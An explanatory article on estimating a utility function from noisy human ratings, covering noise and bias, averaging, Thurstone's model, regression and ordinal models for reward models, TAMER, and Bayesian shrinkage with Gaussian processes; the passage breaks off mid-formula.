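# Estimating a utility function from noisy human ratings

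## Ratings, utility and error

Developers of AI systems often ask people to score the systems' outputs, then use the scores to train the system or to select among its outputs. The same person may score the same output differently on different occasions. For example, someone might give a chatbot's explanation of how a mortgage works 7 out of 10 on Monday and 9 on Thursday. One interpretation is that the person has a fixed opinion of the explanation, worth perhaps 8, and that each score measures this opinion with some error. Estimating a utility function from noisy ratings means using many such scores to infer the opinions behind them.

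A *utility function* assigns each output a number, u, for how good it is by the rater's standards. (Economists often use the term more strictly, for numbers derived from choices between gambles, but the distinction doesn't matter here.) A *rating*, r, is a score that a person gives to one output on its own. We observe r but not u. Rating scales vary. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) lists scales of 3 to 19 points in work on AI models, 5 points at Amazon and 10 at the film site IMDb, and many chatbots offer only a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

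### The basic model

The simplest link between the two is

r = u + error.

*Noise* is error that varies at random between ratings and averages to zero. Its variance is s², so s is the typical size of the error. *Bias* is error that repeats in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. Any calculation also requires an *observation model*, the assumed probability of each rating given the true utility u. The usual choice is a bell curve centred on u. If u = 8, s = 1 and the rater rounds to a whole number, the rater gives an 8 about 38% of the time, a 7 about 24%, a 9 about 24%, and scores further from 8 the remaining 13% or so. A 7 followed by a 9 would therefore not be unusual.

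The pair of scores also allows a crude estimate of s. Subtracting one score from the other cancels u and leaves the difference between the two errors, which has variance 2s². A gap of 2 points therefore suggests s² = 2²/2 = 2, or an s of about 1.4. One pair is far too little to rely on, but a few hundred would give a decent estimate, which is why researchers run a *retest*, in which the same person rates the same item again.

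Whether noise of 1.4 points is large depends on how much the outputs differ in utility. Researchers who measure psychological traits use a quantity called reliability, which Stanford's *Glossary*, part of an online textbook on learning from human preferences, defines as the share of the observed variance that comes from true differences. If the utilities of a batch of answers have a variance of 2, the same as the noise, reliability is 0.5. If they have a variance of 8, the same rater's ratings have a reliability of 0.8.

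The model r = u + error rests on several assumptions. One is that u is stable, so that a person's opinion of the mortgage explanation stays the same all week. Somebody who made an offer on a flat on Wednesday may value the explanation more on Thursday, so a 7 early in the week and a 9 on Thursday could both be accurate. Another assumption is that the errors centre on zero. This cannot hold at the ends of the scale, since a rater who thinks an answer deserves a 10 can only err downwards. The model also assumes that the steps of the scale are equal, so that moving from 3 to 4 represents the same gain as moving from 8 to 9. A rater who gives 7s and 8s freely but keeps 10 for something exceptional does not use the scale that way. Koyejo drops the assumption of equal steps in the lecture slides *Human Preference Models*, treating a 1-to-5 answer as a report of the interval into which the utility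 falls. The four *cutoffs*, the points that separate one answer from the next, are then estimated from the data.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list related conditions in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on human judgements of its outputs.) Raters must share an understanding of what they are judging and hold views that persist across time and context, and the rating form must not distort those views. Ghafouri and colleagues think that many tasks meet these conditions well enough, particularly when one response is clearly better than another. They are much more doubtful about value-laden questions, citing old survey research in which people who were asked the same political questions months apart gave close to random answers to some of them.

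### Why scores disagree

The scores for the mortgage explanation will vary more if there is more than one rater, and the extra variation has several causes that need different treatment.

Some of the variation in ratings occurs within one person between occasions, and may come from mood, attention or whatever the person read just before. Some comes from leniency. A rater who gives everything a point more than a colleague does may still agree completely with the colleague about which answers are better. A retest cannot reveal leniency, because the extra point is in both of the rater's scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on raters who use the scale differently, warns that a model trained on their pooled scores fits an average rater who corresponds to no actual person.

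Raters may also want different things. One likes the explanation because it is thorough, while another wanted only three sentences. Neither is mistaken, and more careful measurement would only make their disagreement clearer. If half of the raters think the answer is worth 9 and half think it is worth 3, the mean of 6 doesn't match any rater's opinion. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that the standard way of training on human feedback treats differing ratings as noisy estimates of one true preference, although research on subjective tasks has found that such disagreement can be reproducible.

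Errors that most raters share are harder to spot because they look like agreement. Suppose the explanation states, fluently but wrongly, that a fixed-rate mortgage can never cost more than a variable one. Raters who do not know better will all score it too high. Calling this an error assumes that u represents what the raters would think if they noticed the mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews evidence that people are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views, which could push many judgements the same way. It also presents the hypothesis that the preferences of raters who work under the same stressful conditions may shift in the same direction. The paper includes a plan for testing this but does not measure the effect.

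### What averaging removes

Averaging several independent ratings of the same answer reduces the noise. Suppose the noise in each rating has standard deviation s = 1 and there are four ratings. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of the four ratings has variance 4. Dividing the sum by 4 divides its variance by 16, so the mean has variance 1/4 and standard deviation 0.5. With n ratings, the standard deviation of the mean is s/√n.

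Now suppose that every rater also overrates the answer by half a point. Each score is then u + 0.5 + noise. Averaging the scores reduces the noise, but the mean still includes the extra half point, however many raters there are.

| Independent ratings | Standard deviation of the noise | Shared bias | Typical total error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
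| 25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

In this example, going from one rating to four is well worth the money, but going from 25 to 100 barely improves the estimate. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' answers are, averages 25 human ratings per example and treats the result as the shared human judgement. This cuts independent noise to a fifth but does not reduce a bias that all 25 people share. Leniency is an intermediate case because it tends to average out when both generous and severe raters take part, but remains in full when one person supplies all the ratings.

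A bias that raised every answer's rating by the same half point would do little harm because the ranking would stay the same, but one that raised only some ratings, such as those of confident answers, could change the ranking.

Raters' errors can also be correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that this reduces the effective number of independent observations. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.2, then n ratings count as n / (1 + 0.2(n − 1)) independent ones. Four ratings count as 2.5, twenty-five as about 4.3, and no number of ratings counts as more than five.

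### Where the model comes from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that an observer who compares the same two specimens repeatedly, such as two samples of handwriting, does not always judge them the same way. He inferred that the excellence an observer perceives in a specimen varies around a most common value, and he measured the distance between two specimens by how often observers put one above the other. In his simplest case, the perceived values of all specimens fluctuate equally and independently, and the distance is √2 × x, in units of the spread of a single specimen's fluctuations. Here x is the point on the standard bell curve that has the observed share of judgements below it. If an observer prefers A to B 84% of the time, x is about 1 and A lies about 1.4 units above B. If the observer prefers each half the time, x and the distance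 are both 0.

For a single observer, Thurstone defined his scale as the spacing that makes the fluctuations in judgment follow a bell curve, so he did not have to assume the curve. A 1-to-10 rating form is not built this way, so treating its steps as equal is an assumption. For a group of observers, Thurstone conceded that the bell curve was an assumption, and a safe one only "if the group is not split in some curious way". Raters who want different things are split in this way, so the assumption is not safe for them.

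Economists took up models of this form in the 1970s under the name random utility. In these models, a person's value for an option is a fixed part plus a random part, and the person picks the option with the highest value at the time. Thurstone had used the word "excellence", and in a companion paper, *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, he warned readers not to confuse the fluctuations in his model with the ordinary error of observation.

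Later work by Nielsen and Jensen (2004), *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, treated inconsistent behaviour as random deviations from an underlying true utility function. Earlier algorithms had looked for a utility function that would explain everything a person did. For real people there is rarely one, except a trivial function such as one that values all outcomes equally and so is compatible with any choice. Nielsen and Jensen gave two algorithms, one that learns from a batch of observations and one that adapts as it goes, for people whose preferences, and therefore u, may change over time. Both approached the true utility function from very small sets of observations. That is encouraging, but this sort of test requires a known true function to check against, and nobody has one for a human rater.

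### From ratings to a function

Thurstone's observers compared two things, whereas the mortgage rater scored one thing alone. In the formal terms of *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), a rating maps a single target to a number, and a comparison records which of two targets is better, or that they are equal. A lenient rater's extra point cancels in a comparison. So does a good mood, since, as Thurstone remarked, an observer in a generous frame of mind sees both specimens as better than usual. But comparisons also lose the overall level. Ratings of 2 and 3 show that two answers are both bad, while a comparison shows only how they rank against each other. Sorting ratings turns them into comparisons, but *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) cautions that this is no substitute for asking people to compare, because the two kinds of judgement carry different errors. In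 experiments on a variety of tasks, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that scores often had significantly more noise per judgement than comparisons. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) says that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, but finds comparisons far more effective for ordering a few close contenders. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information, but that thumbs up or down is one of the most common ways to collect feedback from users of a finished product.

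Average ratings might be enough for judging outputs that people have already rated, but training a language model also requires a score for each new piece of text it produces. The developer therefore fits a function that takes any output and returns an estimate of u. In current systems this is usually a *reward model*, a trained network that predicts human judgements and whose scores developers use to train another system or to select its outputs. If raters liked twenty clear explanations of mortgages, the function can give a high estimate to a similar one that nobody has read. It can also extend the raters' shared biases to new text. For example, if raters overrate a confident tone, the function can learn to reward confidence in text that none of them has seen.

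There are three main ways to estimate a utility function from ratings. Regression fits a function that predicts the score, usually by minimizing the squared error, and keeps the one best fit. The Bayesian approach follows *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska, 2000) in treating a person's utility as an uncertain quantity. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over utilities with mean m and variance v, and combines it with the ratings to get an updated distribution, the *posterior*. Sorting picks a cutoff c, labels outputs rated above it as liked and the rest as disliked, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

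## Fitting the scores by regression

Suppose five people rate the mortgage explanation and give it 7, 9, 8, 8 and 6 out of 10. One way to reduce these to a single number, a, is to minimize the total squared error, which is the sum of (r − a)² over the five ratings r. If a = 8, the total is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 6. If a = 7.6, the mean, the total is 5.2, which is the lowest possible.

Regression does the same with a function in place of a number. It finds the function f that minimises the sum of (r − f(x))² over all the ratings, where r is a rating of output x and f(x) is the function's estimate of that output's utility.

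### What squared error recovers

The best argument for this method is how little it assumes about the noise. Take one output with utility u and ratings r = u + error. The squared error of an estimate f is

(u − f)² + 2(u − f) × error + error².

Over many ratings the middle term averages to zero, because the error does, and the last term averages to the noise variance s². That leaves (u − f)² + s². Noise makes the total larger, but by the same amount whatever f is, so the best f is still u. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve. They can be lopsided, or larger for some outputs than for others, provided that they average to zero for each output. (If they do follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere, the least-squares fit is also the one that makes the observed ratings most probable.)

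Regression can also work with one rating per output, because fitting f uses the ratings of similar outputs to estimate each output's utility. Suppose 400 explanations get one rating each, with independent noise of standard deviation s = 1, and f is a weighted sum of 20 features such as length and the number of worked examples. If utility is a weighted sum of those features, the average error variance of the estimates is s² × 20/400 = 0.05. Averaging would need 20 ratings of every explanation to reach the same error variance.

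A neural network has far more than 20 adjustable weights, often more than there are ratings, so this formula does not apply and the network could fit the noise in the ratings exactly. Developers limit this by stopping training early or by penalising large weights. In ridge regression, this penalty is equivalent to a bell-curve prior on the weights. Each rating changes the weights in proportion to the prediction error, r − f(x), so training can process a very large set of ratings a few at a time.

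### TAMER

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone used regression on human feedback in TAMER, a method they introduced in 2009 for training software agents through approval and disapproval. One of their test tasks was Mountain Car, in which a car sits between two hills and has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb out. Knox and Stone (2011), in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe a procedure that works like this:

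1. The agent is in a state s (the car's position and velocity) and takes an action a (accelerate one way, accelerate the other way, or coast).
2. A human trainer watches and presses one button to approve or another to disapprove. Several presses count roughly as stronger feedback.
3. The program converts the presses to a number and attaches it as a label to the state and action that the trainer was judging.
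4. A regression on all the labels so far gives a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback for any action in any state.
5. In the next state, the agent computes Ĥ for each available action and takes the one with the highest value.

For example, if the predictions for the three actions are −0.4, 0.1 and 1.2, the agent takes the third. The trainer can then approve or disapprove of that choice, and the cycle repeats.

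People's reaction time makes step 3 harder. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011), the car moved seven steps every second, so it was several steps further on by the time the trainer pressed a button. The program therefore spread each label over a short window of recent steps. It then used nearest-neighbours regression, which predicts the feedback for an action by averaging the labels from the most similar states. With d labels it averaged √d of them, so with 400 labels it averaged 20. This reduces noise in the same way as averaging repeated ratings, except that the ratings come from similar states rather than the same one.

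TAMER treats a button press as a judgement of the action as a whole, including its later effects. A trainer who knows the task will approve when the car backs up the wrong hill, because that is how it gains speed. A standard reinforcement learner adds up rewards over future steps, but TAMER therefore doesn't add up predicted approval in this way. Knox and colleagues tested two ways of combining the same fitted function, Ĥ, with a standard learner. One treated Ĥ as reward, adding it to the task's own reward and totalling the sum over time. The other used Ĥ only to influence the choice of action, and it improved on the standard learner alone. Adding Ĥ to the reward helped during training, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the trainer leaving and took about 100 more to recover. Both trainers were coauthors who knew the task well, so the collapse probably wasn't due to careless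 feedback.

In the original experiments, on Tetris and Mountain Car, TAMER agents initially learned much faster than agents without a trainer, but many of the latter eventually performed better. Knox and colleagues attributed this to flawed feedback, since trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. Random mistakes average out in the regression, but if a trainer consistently approves of mediocre driving, the fitted model will accurately predict that approval. The regression also treats feedback as depending only on the state and action, although trainers may become stricter as the agent improves.

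### Reward models for language models

For a language model, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares regression with training on comparisons in this setting. Annotators scored two responses to each prompt from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other attributes, then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. Both kinds of reward model could therefore learn from the same prompts and responses, which earlier public datasets had not allowed.

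For the regression, the team took Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta, and added a layer that converts its internal state at the end of a response into a score. They trained it to minimise the squared difference from the human score. For the comparisons they used the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater prefers A to B with probability

σ(u_A − u_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

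If the two utilities are equal, A's probability of winning is 50%. A lead of 1 for A raises it to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The plain version uses only the winner of each pair. Wang and colleagues also introduced a scaled version, which weights each pair by 1, 2 or 3 in training, depending on how strong the preference was.

They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which a reward model has to score the better one higher.

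| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

With this many pairs, each score has a standard error of about half a point from chance alone, so regression's 0.3-point lead over the scaled version could easily be due to chance. Its 1.5-point lead over the plain version is more likely to be real. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether training uses all the information in it, including how strongly people prefer one response. They had filtered the comparisons heavily, dropping pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or showed no preference on average, so unfiltered comparisons might have given worse results.

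The combined model scored highest (a further adjustment took it to 94.1), presumably because each kind of data contains something that the other lacks. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record such differences, so regression on the scores cannot recover them. Comparisons record these preferences but not how helpful each response is on a fixed scale. The regression model's outputs mostly stay between 0 and 4 and keep their meaning, with 3 for "mostly helpful" and 4 for "perfectly helpful". The best comparison-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to about 2.7, which only mean something relative to other responses to the same prompt. Only the regression model therefore lets a developer discard every response below "mostly helpful". RewardBench does not measure this advantage,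 because it tests only the order within pairs.

In an earlier experiment, regression did worse than fitting comparisons on some tasks, but for a reason that has little to do with human raters. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on judgements of short clips of their behaviour. To separate the effect of the fitting method from human error, they replaced the person with a program that knew the true reward. In one condition, the program reported which of two clips had the higher reward, and the team fitted a Bradley-Terry model to its answers. In the other, it reported each clip's exact total reward, and they fitted the totals by squared error. On the robot tasks, with 700 labels each, comparisons worked much better, even though the scores had no noise. On the Atari games, neither method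 was consistently better.

Christiano and colleagues think that the robots' rewards varied too much in scale. If one clip is worth 900 and another is worth 2, missing the first by 10% adds 8,100 to the total squared error, while missing the second by 100% adds only 4, so the large values almost entirely determine the fit. In the Atari games, they had avoided this problem by reducing rewards to little more than their sign. A 1-to-5 rating scale also prevents extreme values, so this result is weak evidence about regression on ratings. However, their main reason for using comparisons does apply to ratings. They found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

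### Unequal steps

A form with fixed scores avoids extreme values, but its steps may be unequal, as they are for the rater who keeps 10 for something exceptional. Suppose that a rater on a five-point scale is just as sparing with 5s, and that her impression of an answer is its utility u plus bell-curve noise with s = 1. She gives a 1 if the impression is below 1, a 2 if it is between 1 and 2, a 3 between 2 and 3, a 4 anywhere between 3 and 5, and a 5 above that. Her average ratings are:

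| Utility u | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 3.98 |
| 6 | 4.84 |
| 8 | 5.00 |

The utilities rise in equal steps of 2, but the average rating rises by about 1.3, then 1.5, then less than 0.2. Minimizing squared error recovers the average rating, so a regression on this rater's scores would learn the right-hand column, which is a distorted version of u. More ratings would only make the estimate of this distorted version more precise. The earlier argument for regression fails here because the error no longer averages to zero at every level of utility.

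The right-hand column is still in the right order, so a developer can use it to pick the best of ten answers. But comparing average ratings can give the wrong result. Suppose one chatbot always gives answers worth 4, while another gives answers worth 2 half the time and 8 the other half. The second has the higher average utility, 5 against 4, but its average rating is only 3.75, against 3.98 for the first. A developer who chose by average rating would therefore take the worse chatbot.

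Even the order of single answers can reverse when the noise differs between them. Suppose the steps are equal, with cutoffs at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. One answer has a utility of 5.0, but raters' impressions of it vary widely (s = 1.5). Another has a utility of 4.6, and nearly everyone sees it the same way (s = 0.5). The first gets an average rating of 4.41 and the second 4.57, because raters with a poor impression of the first answer can mark it down to 2 or 3, but those with a very good one can't go above 5 to compensate.

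Psychologists have long averaged ratings in this way. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke surveyed three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, the usual name for such rating scales. Every article that analysed ordered ratings treated them as measurements with equal steps. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can create false differences, hide real ones and reverse the order of two averages. They also warn that no analysis that assumes equal steps is sure to reveal the problem.

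Other researchers defend the practice, citing studies dating back to the 1930s in which standard tests worked well on rating data. The two positions are closer than they seem. In the table, the average rating is nearly linear in utility between 0 and 4, so a study with all its items in that range would lose little by treating the steps as equal. The relationship curves most near the top of the scale, where more outputs fall as a system improves.

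### The ordinal model

An ordinal model, like the one in Koyejo's slides, estimates the cutoffs along with the utilities. If c_k is the cutoff between rating k and rating k + 1, then

P(rating at most k) = F(c_k − u),

where F(t) is the probability that the noise is below t. The usual choices for F are the bell curve, which gives the ordered probit model, and the function σ from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the ordered logit. The probability of exactly k is the difference between two neighbouring values:

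P(rating = k) = F(c_k − u) − F(c_(k−1) − u).

The lowest category has no cutoff below it and the highest has none above, so F is 0 at the lower end and 1 at the upper end. With only two categories, there is only one cutoff.

For the rater who gives few 5s, the cutoffs are 1, 2, 3 and 5. An answer with u = 4 gets at most a 3 with probability F(3 − 4) = F(−1) = 0.159, and at most a 4 with probability F(5 − 4) = F(1) = 0.841. The chance of exactly 4 is the difference, 0.683, and the chance of a 5 is 0.159.

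To fit the model, one minimises the loss −log P(rating) over all the ratings, so a prediction has a higher loss the less probable it made the actual rating. If this rater gives an answer a 4, a prediction of u = 4 has a loss of −log 0.683 = 0.38, while predictions of 2 and 6 both have a loss of 1.85. If she gives a 5 instead, the loss is 1.84 for u = 4 and 0.17 for u = 6, and it is even lower for higher predictions. Squared error would penalise a prediction of 8 for missing the 5 by 3 points. Under the ordinal model, a 5 only means that her impression was above the top cutoff, so the model can assign a higher utility to an outstanding answer than to a very good one when other evidence separates them.

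The ratings contain information about where the cutoffs lie. An answer in the middle of this rater's wide fourth interval gets a 4 about 68% of the time, while one in the middle of her narrower third interval gets a 3 only about 38% of the time. So if repeated ratings of the same answer, or of very similar ones, agree much more often at 4 than at 3, the interval for 4 is probably wider.

Less noise around 4 would produce the same pattern. The ordinal model rules this out by assuming that the noise has the same shape and spread everywhere, much as Thurstone defined his scale by making the fluctuations follow a bell curve. The ordinal model therefore avoids regression's assumption of equal steps, but it has to assume a shape for the noise, which regression does not. An ordinal model with one common spread would still be wrong for the answer that provoked mixed impressions. Correcting this would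 mean estimating a separate spread for each answer, which takes many ratings per answer.

For most rating data, unequal steps seem to matter more than the exact shape of the noise. People plainly use scales unevenly, and allowing for this on a five-point scale adds only four numbers to estimate. Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered probit models, and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial for psychologists on fitting ordinal models with free software.

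### Graded comparisons, ranks and rating gaps

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, applied the ordinal model to reward models for language models. Each of their labels compares two responses instead of scoring one, on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). The cutoffs therefore divide up the difference between two rewards, and a lenient rater's extra point on both responses would cancel. Developers had already used such grades, but they set the numbers by hand. The scaled Bradley-Terry loss, for example, counts a strong preference as three weak ones. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learned the cutoffs from the data.

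If every label in the training data already falls between the right cutoffs, doubling all the rewards and cutoffs makes the labels more probable, and doubling them again makes the labels even more probable. The best fit would then have infinitely large rewards and cutoffs. Afsharrad and colleagues proved this and added a penalty on large cutoffs to prevent it.

They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets, with three hand-set methods for comparison, and tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Their best ordinal version, in which "better by k" and "worse by k" have mirror-image cutoffs, had the highest average in seven of the twelve resulting comparisons. On RewardBench, it scored higher than the best hand-set method in one case (84.3% against 80.2%) and lower in another (76.8% against 80.7%). It seems to be modestly better, at most, at telling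 which response is better.

The ordinal model predicted the strength of a preference much better than the hand-set models did. On 448 held-out pairs, it came within one level of the human label 72.5% of the time. The best hand-set model did so 48.7% of the time, using cutoffs that Afsharrad and colleagues fitted after training. The ordinal model also made fewer errors on RewardBench than a plain Bradley-Terry model, 282 against 433, and the average margin by which the wrong response scored higher fell from 3.8 to 0.5. This drop is hard to interpret, because the two models' rewards need not be in the same units and the penalty on the cutoffs may shrink the whole scale.

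Their tests with corrupted labels are more relevant to rating noise. Moving every label by one level left the RewardBench average between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% on clean labels, because the learned cutoffs moved too. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random also did no visible harm, but performance got worse as the share rose. An ordinal model can thus adjust to a distortion of the scale that affects all the labels in the same way. Afsharrad and colleagues did not compare their method with squared-error regression on single ratings, so the advantage of learned cutoffs over ordinary regression on 1-to-5 scores is still mainly theoretical.

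Regression can also use the order of the categories without estimating any cutoffs. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) does this for simulated robots. At each training step, the method draws one clip of behaviour from each rating category, ranks the clips by predicted reward and averages the squared differences between the clips' ranks and their categories. Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the current model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is ((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 2/3. Training adjusts the rewards until the ranks match the ratings. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so the method uses a smoothed version that training can adjust gradually. The method does not use the distance between categories, and clips in the same category can have quite different rewards.

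Kharyal and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the reward functions that minimize this loss are exactly those consistent with the ratings. The proof doesn't cover noisy ratings, because one of its assumptions is that a clip in a higher category is always truly better. Noise is a particular risk when categories are sparse. If a category contains only one clip, every draw includes it, so a mistake in its rating affects the whole of training.

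Eight people each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two robot tasks and chose how many categories to use, from 4 to 12. Although some of them put only a single clip in certain categories, the ranking method led to faster learning and higher final performance than an earlier rating-based method with fixed category boundaries. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small, and performance was measured by the reward built into each task, which may not match what the participants valued.

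Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, brought squared error back in a different role. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by a constant, as that response's reward. Viano and colleagues added the rating gap, the difference between the two responses' ratings. In one of their three methods, the loss for a pair is the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus

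(rating gap − reward gap)² / 2V,

where V is the variance of the noise in the rating gap. The second term is a regression on ratings, with less weight the noisier they are. If both ratings have independent noise of variance s², then V = 2s², so a retest could in principle supply it. Viano and colleagues chose V by trying five values on one model.

Ratings help because comparisons contain little information about large differences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that is 5 units better wins 99.3% of the time, and one that is 10 units better wins 99.995% of the time. Distinguishing a 5-unit difference from a 10-unit one takes hundreds of comparisons, since the worse response wins only about once in 150 even when the difference is 5 units. The gap between two ratings gives the size of the difference directly. Viano and colleagues proved that the data their method needs grows polynomially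 with the range of rewards, whereas for known methods that use comparisons alone it grows exponentially.

They tested the methods on three language models and two benchmarks, with another language model as the judge. A related method, which subtracts a weighted rating gap inside the Bradley-Terry loss, performed best in three of the six experiments. The training ratings came from GPT-4 rather than from people, so this is weak evidence about human ratings. The team did simulate bad ratings by swapping the two responses' scores in 10% or 30% of pairs. Performance fell quickly when the ratings had a high weight, but hardly changed when the weight was lower. Ratings therefore seem worth adding even when they are poor, but only if the developer has a reasonable idea of how noisy they are. These methods use only the gap between ratings, so they treat a pair rated 1 and 2 the same as a pair rated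 4 and 5.

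## Inferring a range of possible utilities with Bayes' rule

Regression gives one estimate for each output, whether the output has one rating or twenty. Suppose one explanation of mortgages has a single rating of 10, and another has twenty ratings that average 9. The first has the higher average, but most people would trust the second more, since a rater in a generous mood could easily give a 10 to an explanation worth 8.

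A Bayesian estimate takes this into account by treating each rating as evidence about u and assigning a probability to every possible value of u. The developer can then see how uncertain the estimate is, what it implies for similar outputs, and where another rating would help most.

### The posterior for one output

Before anyone rates the output, the prior for u is a bell curve with mean m and variance v. Each rating is u plus independent bell-curve noise with variance s². By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of any value of u is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the ratings if that value were true:

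exp(−(u − m)²/2v) × exp(−(r₁ − u)²/2s²) × … × exp(−(rₙ − u)²/2s²).

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Expanding the squares and collecting the terms that contain u gives

−½ × [(1/v + n/s²) × u² − 2 × (m/v + sum of ratings/s²) × u].

This is a quadratic in u, so the posterior is another bell curve. Completing the square gives its centre and spread:

posterior mean = (m/v + sum of ratings/s²) / (1/v + n/s²)

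posterior variance = 1 / (1/v + n/s²).

Suppose the typical explanation has a utility of 6, the explanations' utilities have a variance v of 4, and the rating noise has a variance s² of 2, as estimated from the pair of scores 7 and 9. A developer can get such numbers from data. A retest gives s², and single ratings of many outputs have a variance of v + s², so if that variance is 6, v is 6 − 2 = 4.

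For the explanation with one rating of 10, the posterior mean is (6/4 + 10/2) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 8.67, with a standard deviation of 1.15. For the one with twenty ratings averaging 9, the mean is 8.93 and the standard deviation is 0.31. The second explanation now has the higher mean and is also much safer. If anything worth less than 7 would be unacceptable, the first explanation has about a 7% chance of being unacceptable, and the second has practically none.

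### Shrinkage

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the ratings and the prior:

w × average rating + (1 − w) × m, where w = n / (n + s²/v).

Statisticians call the pull towards m *shrinkage*. The prior counts for as much as s²/v ratings, which is half a rating in this example. With a single rating, w is v/(v + s²), which is the reliability of the ratings. For an answer with an average rating of 9, the estimate changes with the number of ratings as follows:

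| Ratings (average 9) | Posterior mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 8.67 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 8.93 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 8.99 | 0.14 |

Shrinkage helps because high ratings tend to be overestimates. Answers worth 8 are more common than answers worth 12, so a rating of 10 more often comes from a good answer rated too high than from a superb answer rated too low. Over all the explanations, shrinking a single rating cuts the average squared error from 2 to 1.33, but it makes the estimates for exceptional answers less accurate. If an answer is worth 10, the shrunken estimate from one rating averages 8.67, and its expected squared error is 2.67, compared with 2 for the raw rating.

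A developer can get the same estimates from regression. Taking the logarithm of the posterior, reversing its sign and multiplying by 2s² gives, apart from a constant,

sum of (r − u)² + (s²/v) × (u − m)².

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second is a ridge penalty of strength s²/v on departures from m. The same steps work for a function f that is a weighted sum of features. If each weight has a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and variance v, the most probable weights minimise

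sum of (r − f(x))² + (s²/v) × sum of squared weights,

which is ridge regression. The peak of a bell curve is also its mean, so ridge regression and the posterior mean agree exactly. A developer who tries several penalties and keeps the one that best predicts new ratings is in effect estimating s²/v. The posterior therefore adds nothing to the point estimate here. It adds the standard deviations.

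### Outputs that nobody has rated

A *Gaussian process* extends this calculation to outputs without ratings. It is a prior over whole functions, under which the utilities of any set of outputs jointly follow a bell curve and similar outputs have correlated utilities. A formula called the kernel sets the correlations. Benavoli (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, gives a typical one, in which the covariance between two outputs is

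v × exp(−d²/2ℓ²).

Here d is the distance between the two outputs' features, and the lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between their utilities falls as d grows. The correlation is 0.61 when d = ℓ and 0.01 when d = 3ℓ.

Suppose the explanation with the single 10 is the only one with a rating. If another explanation's utility has correlation ρ with it, the posterior for that second explanation is a bell curve with

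mean = m + ρ × (r − m) × v/(v + s²)

variance = v − ρ² × v²/(v + s²).

| Distance from the rated explanation | Correlation ρ | Posterior mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 8.67 | 1.15 |
| ℓ/2 | 0.88 | 8.35 | 1.39 |
| ℓ | 0.61 | 7.62 | 1.74 |
| 2ℓ | 0.14 | 6.36 | 1.99 |
| 3ℓ | 0.01 | 6.03 | 2.00 |

The rating of 10 raises the estimated utility of a close neighbour almost as much as that of the rated item. At a distance of 3ℓ the rating has almost no influence, so the estimate and its uncertainty are nearly the same as in the prior.

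With many rated outputs, the formulas have the same form but use matrices. If K holds the covariances among the rated outputs and k those between the rated outputs and the new one, then

mean = m + kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹(r − m)

variance = v − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k,

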